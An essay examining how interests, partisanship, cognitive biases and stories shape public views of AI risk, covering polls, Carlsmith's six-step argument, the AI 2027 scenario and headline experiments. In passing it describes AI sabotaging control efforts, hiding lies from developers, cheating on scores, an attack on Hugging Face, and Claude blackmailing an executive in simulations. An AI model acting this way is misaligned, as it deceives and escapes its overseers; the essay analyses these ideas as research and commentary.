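Investors in AI, however, usually have more to gain from reassurance. In September 2026 Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, called the warnings "hyperbolic scare tactics" that he thought were hiding a political agenda, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax': President Trump Pushes Back Against AI Alarmism*. But an investor who has bet against AI companies would profit if people decided that the technology was useless or that governments were about to ban it.

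Workers can also be drawn to either alarming or dismissive claims about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He would benefit from a slowdown, so he has a reason to welcome alarming claims. But a translator who spent ten years learning her trade might prefer to believe that machines will never do it well, and dismiss AI as hype.

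Polls show differences that fit these interests. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 52% of people in households earning more than $200,000 thought AI would do more good than harm in their daily lives, against 26% of those earning less than $50,000. The richer group probably owns more shares, but its workers were also more likely to use AI in their jobs (62%, against 11% in the poorer group). Perhaps they like AI because they have money in it, or because they find it useful at work, and we can't tell which from the poll.

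### Other people's jobs and your own

In the same poll, 70% of adults thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of the 800 employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, commented that people seemed more willing to predict a tougher market than to picture themselves losing out. They may be fooling themselves.

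They may not be. Suppose AI eliminates 100 of every 1,000 jobs. All 1,000 workers would be right to predict fewer jobs, and 900 of them would be right to think their own job was safe. One question also measures what people think is likely, while the other measures how concerned they are. A worker who retires next year can expect AI to replace her and not mind. And AI could reduce job opportunities without making anyone's present job obsolete, if employers hired fewer people.

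The answers from different kinds of worker look fairly sensible too. Blue-collar and white-collar workers were about equally likely to predict fewer jobs (73% and 71%), but 60% of blue-collar workers weren't concerned at all about their own jobs, compared with 41% of white-collar workers. A plumber who thinks AI will mostly replace office staff could predict fewer jobs and be unconcerned about their own without wishful thinking.

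A better test would be to ask each worker how likely she is to lose her job to AI within ten years, and what share of all workers will. If the workers are representative and their answers are accurate, the average chance should equal the share. If they said on average that 30% of workers would lose their jobs but put their own chance at 10%, they couldn't all be right. We still wouldn't know whether they were too hopeful about themselves or whether news stories had made them too gloomy about everyone else.

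The same caution applies to Pew's February survey, in which 40% expected AI to be bad for society over 20 years but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. An eighty-year-old could reasonably expect AI to harm society but not them, since they may not live through most of that period.

### Agreeing with your own side

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people often judge risks in ways that protect their standing in a group they care about. He calls this identity-protective cognition. If one person is wrong about climate change, her mistake does her almost no harm, and much the same is true of a mistake about existential risk from AI. But she could lose her friends' respect by disagreeing with them about climate change. She therefore has a good reason, perhaps without knowing it, to interpret the evidence as they do.

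His best-known experiment, which he ran with Ellen Peters and others, tested whether people who are good with numbers resist this. The researchers gave 1,111 Americans a small table of results. For some, the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the patients who used the cream, 75% improved, against 84% of those who didn't, so the patients without it did better. At a glance the cream can seem to work, because the biggest number in the table, 223, is the number of users who improved. Other participants saw the same numbers with labels about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In some versions the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer.

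Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than innumerate ones. Kahan argues that people who liked the answer they saw at a glance stopped there, while those who disliked it had a reason to work out the percentages, which only the numerate could do.

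This finding has held up badly. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman failed to reproduce it in 2017, although Kahan and Peters disputed their interpretation. In an experiment, Therese Lind and colleagues asked 1,015 Swedes to interpret figures on refugees and crime. People with a nationalist outlook were 18 percentage points more likely than those with a global outlook to read the figures correctly when they linked more refugees to more crime, and 20 points less likely when they linked more refugees to less crime. But numerate people were less biased than others. In 2023, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

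So people do sometimes read the same figures in the way that suits their side, but we have little reason to think that clever people do this more. That also weakens the evidence Bénabou and Tirole cited that reflective people are the most prone to self-serving reasoning about politics.

### Is the danger of AI becoming a party question?

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax". Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’: Trump rejects AI danger warnings* reports that he compared it to "the Global Warming Scam" and to the investigations into his links with Russia. Many Americans already know what their party expects them to think about those subjects. If Kahan is right, adding AI to the list could make concern about it look disloyal among Republicans and sensible among Democrats.

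Kahan has described something similar happening with vaccines. The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines both protect against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. American states had added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school requirements with little fuss, but the HPV vaccine became a partisan fight in 2006 and 2007. He blamed this on people first hearing about the HPV vaccine through political battles over making it compulsory for girls.

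Politicians had not split cleanly along party lines over AI when Trump spoke. Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) reports that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, were about to hold a joint event in favour of human-controlled AI. Members of both parties also supported a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. Trump told a conference the same day that "we have to be a little bit careful".

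*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) used a Pew survey of 5,023 adults to show that Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023 but no longer were by June 2025. Later polls mostly show Democrats more worried.

| Date and poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited about AI | 59% | 46% |
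| June 2025, Anderson and Bishop | The same | 50% | 51% |
| March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned about AI | 28% | 49% |
| September 2026, Blaze Media | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 61% | 72% |
| September 2026, Blaze Media | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 44% | 58% |
| October 2026, Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | About half | About three-quarters |

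(The September figures are for people who voted right or left in the 2024 presidential election.)

The questions differ, so the rows don't form a trend. But a gap of 21 points already existed in March, so Trump's posts can't have started the division. They could have widened it, but we can't tell from *Politico*'s poll, because Public First was already interviewing people when the posts appeared.

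The parties also disagree less about the danger than about what to do. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that many Americans who saw serious risks also wanted to stay ahead of China, particularly Trump's voters. Someone can think extinction fairly likely and still oppose an American pause because he believes, rightly or wrongly, that China wouldn't stop.

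Opinions of the government have changed much more. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figure had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. The obvious explanation is that a Republican had replaced a Democrat in the White House. The shift could reflect tribal loyalty or a sensible judgement about which politicians would write the rules. Democrats may have become more worried about AI itself for the same reason.

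Political loyalty can make people in either party more or less worried about AI. A Democrat might become more alarmed because Trump calls the danger a hoax, or less alarmed because the people warning about it are billionaires. Professional loyalty can also influence people's views, since a programmer whose colleagues laugh at talk of extinction will find it awkward to take the idea seriously in front of them.

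### Not wanting to be fooled

The day after Trump's posts, Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, explained what the president had meant. He said "we've all seen this movie before", in which the media get worked up and everybody hears that they will be dead in ten years. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, which quotes Johnson, also quotes Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, as saying that we can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say" but should believe them when they call their technology dangerous.

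Both audiences distrust powerful people who want to be believed, and neither wants to be fooled. Johnson's listeners can avoid that by refusing to panic, and Greer's by rejecting the industry's promises to regulate itself. The fear of being fooled will therefore lead people to dismiss the warnings if they are worried about hype, and to welcome them if they are worried about corporate reassurance.

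People also tend to assume that cynics are more intelligent, as Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht found in *The Cynical Genius Illusion* (2019). But in data from about 200,000 people in 30 countries, cynics did worse on average on tests of ability. Commentators who call every warning about AI a marketing trick, or every reassurance a cover-up, may therefore get undeserved credit for insight.

People who feel well informed about AI tend to have stronger opinions about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited, by 12% to 3%. Learning about AI may give people good reasons for both feelings. But the poll only measured how much people felt they knew, and people with strong opinions about AI may not like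 to admit that they know hardly anything about it.

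## How does a story make an AI future seem more likely?

A story can change what people expect even when they have nothing to gain from the answer. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (Both are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

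The longer prediction can't be more probable than the shorter one. Every future with both an invasion and a suspension of relations includes a suspension, and relations could also be suspended for other reasons. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a chain of events more probable than one of the events in it.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in students, who gave a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, but only a 2.2% chance to a flood that deadly happening anywhere in North America for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge a prediction partly by how well its parts fit together. An invasion explains a diplomatic crisis, so adding it makes the crisis easier to believe in, even though the prediction now requires both events to happen.

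In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. Each added detail quickly lowers the probability that the whole prediction is right. If a prediction has ten details, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

But each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Some who saw the short version may not have thought of Poland. In that case, the other group learned from the story about a real way for relations to collapse, and the mistake may have been the low estimate of 0.14%. Similarly, someone whose p(doom) doubles after she reads a vivid scenario may have been swayed by the detail, or she may have learned of a danger she had overlooked.

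The wording of a question also matters. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, examines the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's claim that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. We have no record of other civilisations that built advanced AI, so we can't count how many survived, and it is easy to judge the risk by how coherent a story is instead.

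### Absorption and imagination

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published four experiments on what happens when people become absorbed in a story. One of their stories was about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Absorbed readers also marked fewer parts of the text when asked to point out anything that seemed untrue. Telling people that the story was fiction made little difference.

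In one experiment, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions designed to keep them from becoming absorbed in a story, and those readers' beliefs followed the story less closely. This suggests that absorption itself affects belief, and not only that people who already agree with a story find it easier to get absorbed. A reader eager to learn whether the whistleblower in an AI thriller will get her memo to the newspapers is probably not checking whether the AI has enough computer chips to do what the author says it does.

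Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, if the event is easy to imagine. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, students who imagined catching the disease thought they were more likely to get it than students who only read about it. When the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, imagining the disease made it seem less likely. A killer robot is much easier to picture than humanity losing control of its future because thousands of offices each made a sensible decision to let AI handle a little more of their work. People who try and fail to picture that loss of control may decide it couldn't happen.

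People sometimes go further and use fiction as if it were evidence. Yudkowsky complained about this in 2007, after finding that people often responded to any mention of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. A screenwriter makes the machines rebel because the film needs an enemy, so the film isn't evidence of how often real machines would rebel. Yudkowsky pointed out that it can still shape the discussion, because people start from the film and ask how reality might differ, when they had no reason to start there. People who dismiss extinction because it sounds like science fiction make the same mistake, since a danger is no less real because someone made a film about it.

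Films also leave out futures that would be boring to watch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this "good-story bias" in 2002. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. Such an extinction could be far more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but few people would want to watch it. If our sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, we will overestimate the probability of futures that make good plots.

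The same bias can affect specialists who have read the same few scenarios. Many early discussions of existential risk from AI described a single system that rapidly improves itself and takes over the world. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith says that some people he has met assume the danger depends on such a sudden leap. He disagrees, because many AI systems of similar ability could compete and cooperate for years and still leave humans without power, much as chimpanzees have little say in the world even though no single human rules it.

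### An argument in six steps

Carlsmith mainly wanted to set out the case for existential risk as a list of claims that people could dispute one at a time. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. All the claims concern the period up to 2070.

| Claim, in simplified form | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that is very capable, makes plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
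| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look useful but would seek power against our wishes | 40% | 21% |
| Some AI in use does seek power, causing damage of perhaps a trillion dollars | 65% | 14% |
| In the end, nearly all of humanity loses its power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

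The whole calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

When these six events are told as a story, they follow one another so naturally that many readers would probably put the chance of all six happening well above 5%. Readers can also use the table to see where they disagree with Carlsmith. Someone who thinks safe AI will be easy to build can lower the third figure to 10%, which brings the overall probability to about 1.3%.

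But the figures are only Carlsmith's judgements. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* compares p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before they were six. Anyone could check Graunt's sums against the records, but no such records exist for checking Carlsmith's 40%. Multiplying it by five other judgements doesn't make it more reliable.

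In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the individual probabilities are enough to do that. For example, raising both of the 40% figures to 60% would bring the total to about 12%.

Other critics thought the method itself made the answer too low. Yudkowsky calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" to break an event into many steps, give each a moderate probability and multiply them until the event looks very unlikely. Nate Soares made this objection to Carlsmith's report in 2021. For example, in August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver described six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each one, which made Trump's overall chance roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later wrote that he had acted like a pundit.

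A 2% event can happen without the forecaster having made a mistake, but Silver may have set the odds for the later hurdles too low. If Trump got past the first four, he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and his chances at the last two should have been much better than even.

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer even when steps are correlated, as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance, but the second happens 90% of the time when the first does. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Ignoring the connection gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Carlsmith did try to estimate the right kind of probability, but that takes a lot of imagination. His fifth step assumes that AI has already done enormous damage against people's wishes, which means that the methods for controlling it have failed badly. Someone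 making the estimate in 2021, before any of this had happened, might not have fully imagined how much worse humanity's chances would be by then.

People may also be reluctant to say that any step is nearly certain. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, while six at 70% multiply to 12%. This matters more when there are more steps, and the number of steps is partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covers much the same argument but has separate claims about whether AI will develop the wrong goals and whether it will seek power to achieve them. Splitting a 40% step in two makes no difference if the parts get, say, 80% and 50%. But if someone cautiously gives each part 50%, the two multiply to 25%, and the total falls by more than a third only because the step was split.

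The six steps also describe only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. For instance, a government could use obedient AI to build a devastating weapon. Carlsmith recognised these problems and noted that his figure might be better understood as a lower bound.

These are good reasons to suspect that an estimate of this kind is too low, but we can't tell from them by how much. We could just as easily break survival into steps. Companies must notice that their AI has the wrong goals, find a repair that works, and persuade their competitors to use it. Multiplying the probabilities of those steps would make survival look unlikely. To choose between these breakdowns, we need to know whether a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong or could follow from any one of them, and that depends on how AI and the institutions around it work.

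### The stories we already know

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics about common stories about AI. The academics thought these stories were either too hopeful, with AI as a "silver bullet" for the world's problems, or too threatening, with AI taking our jobs or surpassing and overpowering us. They thought stories about ordinary uses, such as cooking, gardening and caring for the elderly, were missing. The interviews took place in 2020, before ChatGPT, and the study recorded experts' opinions of the stories but did not count the stories. Still, a few familiar plots keep coming up in arguments about AI.

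The oldest story about AI is of a machine that rebels. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot", artificial workers exterminate humanity. The plot makes AI seem dangerous, but Hollywood versions usually give the humans a fighting chance because a one-sided fight would make a poor film. A viewer may come away expecting that machines will turn on us and that we will notice in time and win.

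In another familiar plot, technology saves us. In this story, AI cures cancer and fixes the climate, and anyone who wants to slow down is responsible for the patients who die waiting. This may turn out to be partly true, but the story usually leaves out the trials, factories and hospitals needed to turn a discovery into treatment for patients, and the possibility that the same AI could help someone create a disease.

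People who are tired of warnings often prefer stories about panics that came to nothing. They often cite the millennium bug. Many computers stored years as two digits, and experts feared widespread failures when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the repairs may have worked. Although "it was all a fuss about nothing" makes a better story, both explanations are probably partly true, since some countries that did much less also had few problems.

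In the story of an inevitable race, if we don't build powerful AI first, our enemies will. Politicians told a similar story about nuclear missiles in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States had more long-range missiles. A race can be real, but believing in one gives each side a reason to speed up, which the other side then takes as proof of a race. The story can make people more afraid of China and less worried about their own country's AI, because being cautious seems like letting China win.

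One of these stories makes human extinction sound acceptable by presenting AI as humanity's worthy successor. It says we should be as proud of AI as parents are of a child who outgrows them. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this comparison in the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. In 2025, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argued that such ideas are likely to spread because the danger of AI is painful to think about, especially for people who are building it. If they believe that being replaced is noble or inevitable, they no longer have to feel torn. His explanation suggests that people can accept an alarming prediction and still find a comforting story to tell about it. It doesn't prove that the successor would be unworthy, and people's attachment to humanity could equally be explained psychologically.

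Even the view that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, is a story in this sense. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel compared this view with Yudkowsky and Soares's and found that each seemed convincing until she turned to the other. She thinks this happens because the parts of each story support one another so well that a faulty assumption is hard to spot from outside.

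### AI 2027

One of the best-known recent stories about AI began as a forecasting exercise. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month account of how superhuman AI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo led the work, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that can do its programmers' work by early 2027. China steals the model. The AI then improves itself, and within about a year it is far more intelligent than any human. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their efforts to control it, somebody leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other,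 the company pauses for a few months and makes its AI safe.

Lifland explained the choice to write a scenario in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He said that a future "feels more pressing or real" as a scenario than as an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to read it to the end. Tversky and Kahneman's findings suggest that the same sense of realism is a good reason to be careful with scenarios. When Kokotajlo and Lifland announced theirs, they were open about their uncertainty and said they hoped it would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". They included two endings partly because they feared a single one would make them look more certain than they were.

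In writing the story, its authors learned that they couldn't come up with believable political events leading to a long pause, so they couldn't write a happy ending in which humanity needs one to make AI safe. The happy ending they published works only because a short pause happens to be enough. They also had to specify the AI's exact goals, and Lifland recalled giving the ones they chose a probability of only perhaps 10% or 20%.

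They may still have thought a catastrophe was more likely than this scenario, because an AI with different goals could also kill everyone. A critic who shows that the whole scenario has a one-in-a-million chance has shown very little about how likely extinction is. Similarly, a detailed forecast written today for a particular day next year will almost certainly be wrong in some way, but it could easily rain that day.

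Always choosing the likeliest event also produces a story with too few surprises. Suppose, as Lifland did, that every month there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary. The best guess for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a writer who always follows the best guess will describe three years without an extraordinary event. But the chance of at least one such event in 36 months is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. The writer therefore has to include some surprises, even though each one will probably be wrong. Lifland thinks they may have included too few.

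A story is also harder to revise than a number. When the team started writing, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI would match human experts at nearly everything by 2027. By the time they published, he had moved that date to 2028, and Lifland expected the key advances later still. But moving the plot back a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they mostly kept it as it was. Lifland said the title led many readers to focus on 2027 more than the team had expected.

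Some critics attacked the calculations behind the scenario. A blogger called titotal objected that one of the growth curves would rise towards infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and changed the model, but he did not accept the broader complaint that such exercises have little value. Another critic answered with his own forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, which predicts that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself by the end of that year and that nothing particularly scary will have happened.

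### How the authors graded their story

Because the scenario contained dates and figures, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) could compare the group's own predictions with what happened.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
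| When the leading company would be worth $500 billion | June | October |
| The leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, they found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the story, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the plot. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule. Part of the shortfall arose because they had started from too high an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. A randomised trial from that period by the research group METR found that experienced programmers took longer with AI tools.

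A later assessment, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), put the pace at between 70% and 90%. This is higher than the earlier grade, but the two cover different sets of predictions because the later one left out some older ones, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The assessment also acknowledged some clear misses. In the story, the Chinese government had brought the country's AI projects together by the middle of 2026, but there was no sign of that in reality. The largest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI, although the assessment said the survey used to measure this may have been a poor choice.

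This is a respectable record for such a detailed forecast, even though the authors graded it themselves. But so far they have only been able to grade the early predictions, and someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could also have predicted that OpenAI's revenue would grow quickly. The two views disagree much more about whether AI will later improve itself, deceive its makers and take control. The accuracy of the early revenue figures is little evidence about those later events, but readers may be tempted to trust the end of the story because the beginning came true.

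Using a single figure for pace has a similar weakness. It means assuming that events are following the same plot more slowly, so a missed prediction mainly pushes the dates back. The forecasters say they check whether events are heading somewhere else entirely, but a percentage can't show that.

Kokotajlo's reputation also rests on an earlier story, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in 2021. Alexander praised it as remarkably accurate in *Introducing AI 2027*, the Astral Codex Ten post he wrote to announce the new scenario. The story also got some things wrong, such as predicting a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Its successes are a good reason to read Kokotajlo's next forecast with interest, but many people wrote predictions about AI in 2021, and we mostly hear about those that turned out well.

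### Can anyone test a story about doom?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of the start-up Mechanize, argues that the best-known argument that AI will cause human extinction is mostly storytelling. It complains that nearly every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts with a parable or is itself fiction. One of the book's three parts tells the story of an imaginary AI called Sable. The chapter on why AI would develop strange goals has about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an invented company, but almost no research on real AI.

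More fundamentally, Barnett and his co-authors object that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If an AI behaves badly, Yudkowsky and Soares can say they expected it, and if it behaves well, they can say it was trained to seem friendly and that we still don't know what it wants. Barnett and his co-authors call this method "more theology than science" and compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone.

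Yudkowsky has warned people against using fiction as evidence, so it is awkward that his book contains so much of it. But a parable can explain an argument without being offered as proof. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply to that essay, describes his love of metaphors as an unfortunate quirk that makes the arguments look worse than they are. Mechanize's founders use analogies too. Besides the biscuit analogy, they compare future AI to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world.

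The charge that the theory can't be tested is more serious. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. The objection is reasonable up to a point, since engineers can accept a calculation that a bridge will collapse without watching it happen. But they have tested the theory behind that calculation on many other bridges. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have a theory of AI that has been tested that way, yet both have put the chance that superintelligence would kill us above 95%. An argument that has faced so few tests doesn't seem to justify that much confidence.

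Mechanize's own view has much the same problem. Its founders expect AI to become powerful gradually, giving us time to notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that fixes which work on weak AI will fail once it is strong enough to defeat us. Both sides can therefore expect chatbots to become better behaved over the next few years, so seeing that happen wouldn't prove either side wrong.

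Carlsmith also points out that punishing an AI for lying may teach it to be honest, or may teach it to avoid only the lies that developers can detect. Either way, developers would catch it lying less often as it became more capable. A lack of observed bad behaviour would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it looks, but still some evidence, because an AI that tried to deceive people would probably be caught occasionally.

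Bad behaviour can also be ambiguous. Someone who already believed that machines would rebel could see the attack on Hugging Face, eight months after Mechanize's essay, as an early sign of that rebellion. But Mechanize had accepted in the essay that AI would sometimes cheat to get a better score, and the break-in can also be read as a much more serious case of that. To learn more from such events, each side would have to predict behaviour in the next generation of AI that the other side doesn't expect.

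### Stories as preparation

Tversky and Kahneman, who showed how scenarios can mislead, also thought they were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. They pointed out that scenarios tend to favour a plan's success over its failure, because success is easy to follow step by step, while failure could come about in dozens of ways that are each unlikely. A story in which an AI carefully takes over the world, or a company carefully makes its AI safe, may therefore lead readers to underestimate how many things could go wrong with the plan.

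Planners can accept these limits because they don't need the story to come true. A hospital can use a train crash drill to find out whether ambulances can get in and whether it has enough blood, even if a crash is unlikely or would involve a different number of passengers. The AI Futures Project had a similar purpose in its next scenario, which describes what governments should do as well as what might happen. Lifland said before its release that writing a story forced the team to work out what the rules of an international agreement would have to be.

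The best-known success of scenario planning comes from Shell, whose planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s in which oil-producing countries sharply raised their prices. When that happened in 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about what to do. We should be a little suspicious of such a good story, because people rarely tell stories about companies that prepared for a crisis that never came.

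## How far do people's views move when they are told about AI dangers?

The classic experiments on stories and belief were about a stabbing, an invasion of Poland and an invented disease. Since 2024, a few teams have tested messages about AI, including headlines, articles, videos and a public talk. People's views usually moved, but in the randomised experiments the average change was well under one step on a five-point scale.

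### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They conducted three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

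Some people read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in subject.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the estimated effects of reading the extinction headlines.

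| What people rated | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| The same (1–10) | Not asked | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | Not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably pass the usual test of statistical significance by luck, so the researchers corrected for this. Only three of the effects in the table remained statistically significant after the correction: the two increases on the five-point scale for existential catastrophe, and the first increase for present harms.

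A rise of a quarter of a point is about 6% of the range of a five-point scale. The question was also muddled, because it asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" something. Hoes and Gilardi later recognised that answers might mix up likelihood and impact. The headlines made people slightly more willing to say that AI could cause a catastrophe, which is a weaker claim than saying it will.

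### Do people forget about present harms?

People who read the extinction headlines mostly rated present harms about the same or slightly higher. Critics who accuse AI companies of using extinction as a distraction assume that people who hear about it will care less about bias, deepfakes or lost jobs, and this result is evidence against that assumption.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It is also the kind of distraction we would most expect, because a faked video may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But in June the estimate was a small rise, and a simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. There may be a slight contrast effect, but these experiments give little support to the idea that fear of extinction makes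 people worry less about other harms.

People in the June experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, but gave both about the same score for impact. The impact scores may reflect general concern, since it is hard to believe that people thought biased software would matter as much as a catastrophe for the whole species. If so, the scores would not be a sensitive measure of distraction.

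These ratings also don't force participants to choose between harms, since they could give every harm a nine. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence against the claim that readers stop caring about present harms, but their experiments can't show whether talk of extinction takes up time in interviews and hearings.

### Saying that AI "thinks"

Another common complaint is that researchers and journalists write that a chatbot "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics say this encourages people to imagine a mind and overestimate what the program can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such words have these effects.

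Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited American adults with no background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answered more questions. The articles explained either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that choose what Netflix and Amazon show us. The researchers edited the articles into versions that described the systems in human-like terms and versions that described them plainly. For example, readers of a human-like version were told that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the plain version were told that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

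A separate group read three unedited warnings: a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. After the researchers dropped people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained, 97 of whom had read the warnings.

This table shows the average change in each group on three of the measures, all with five-point scales.

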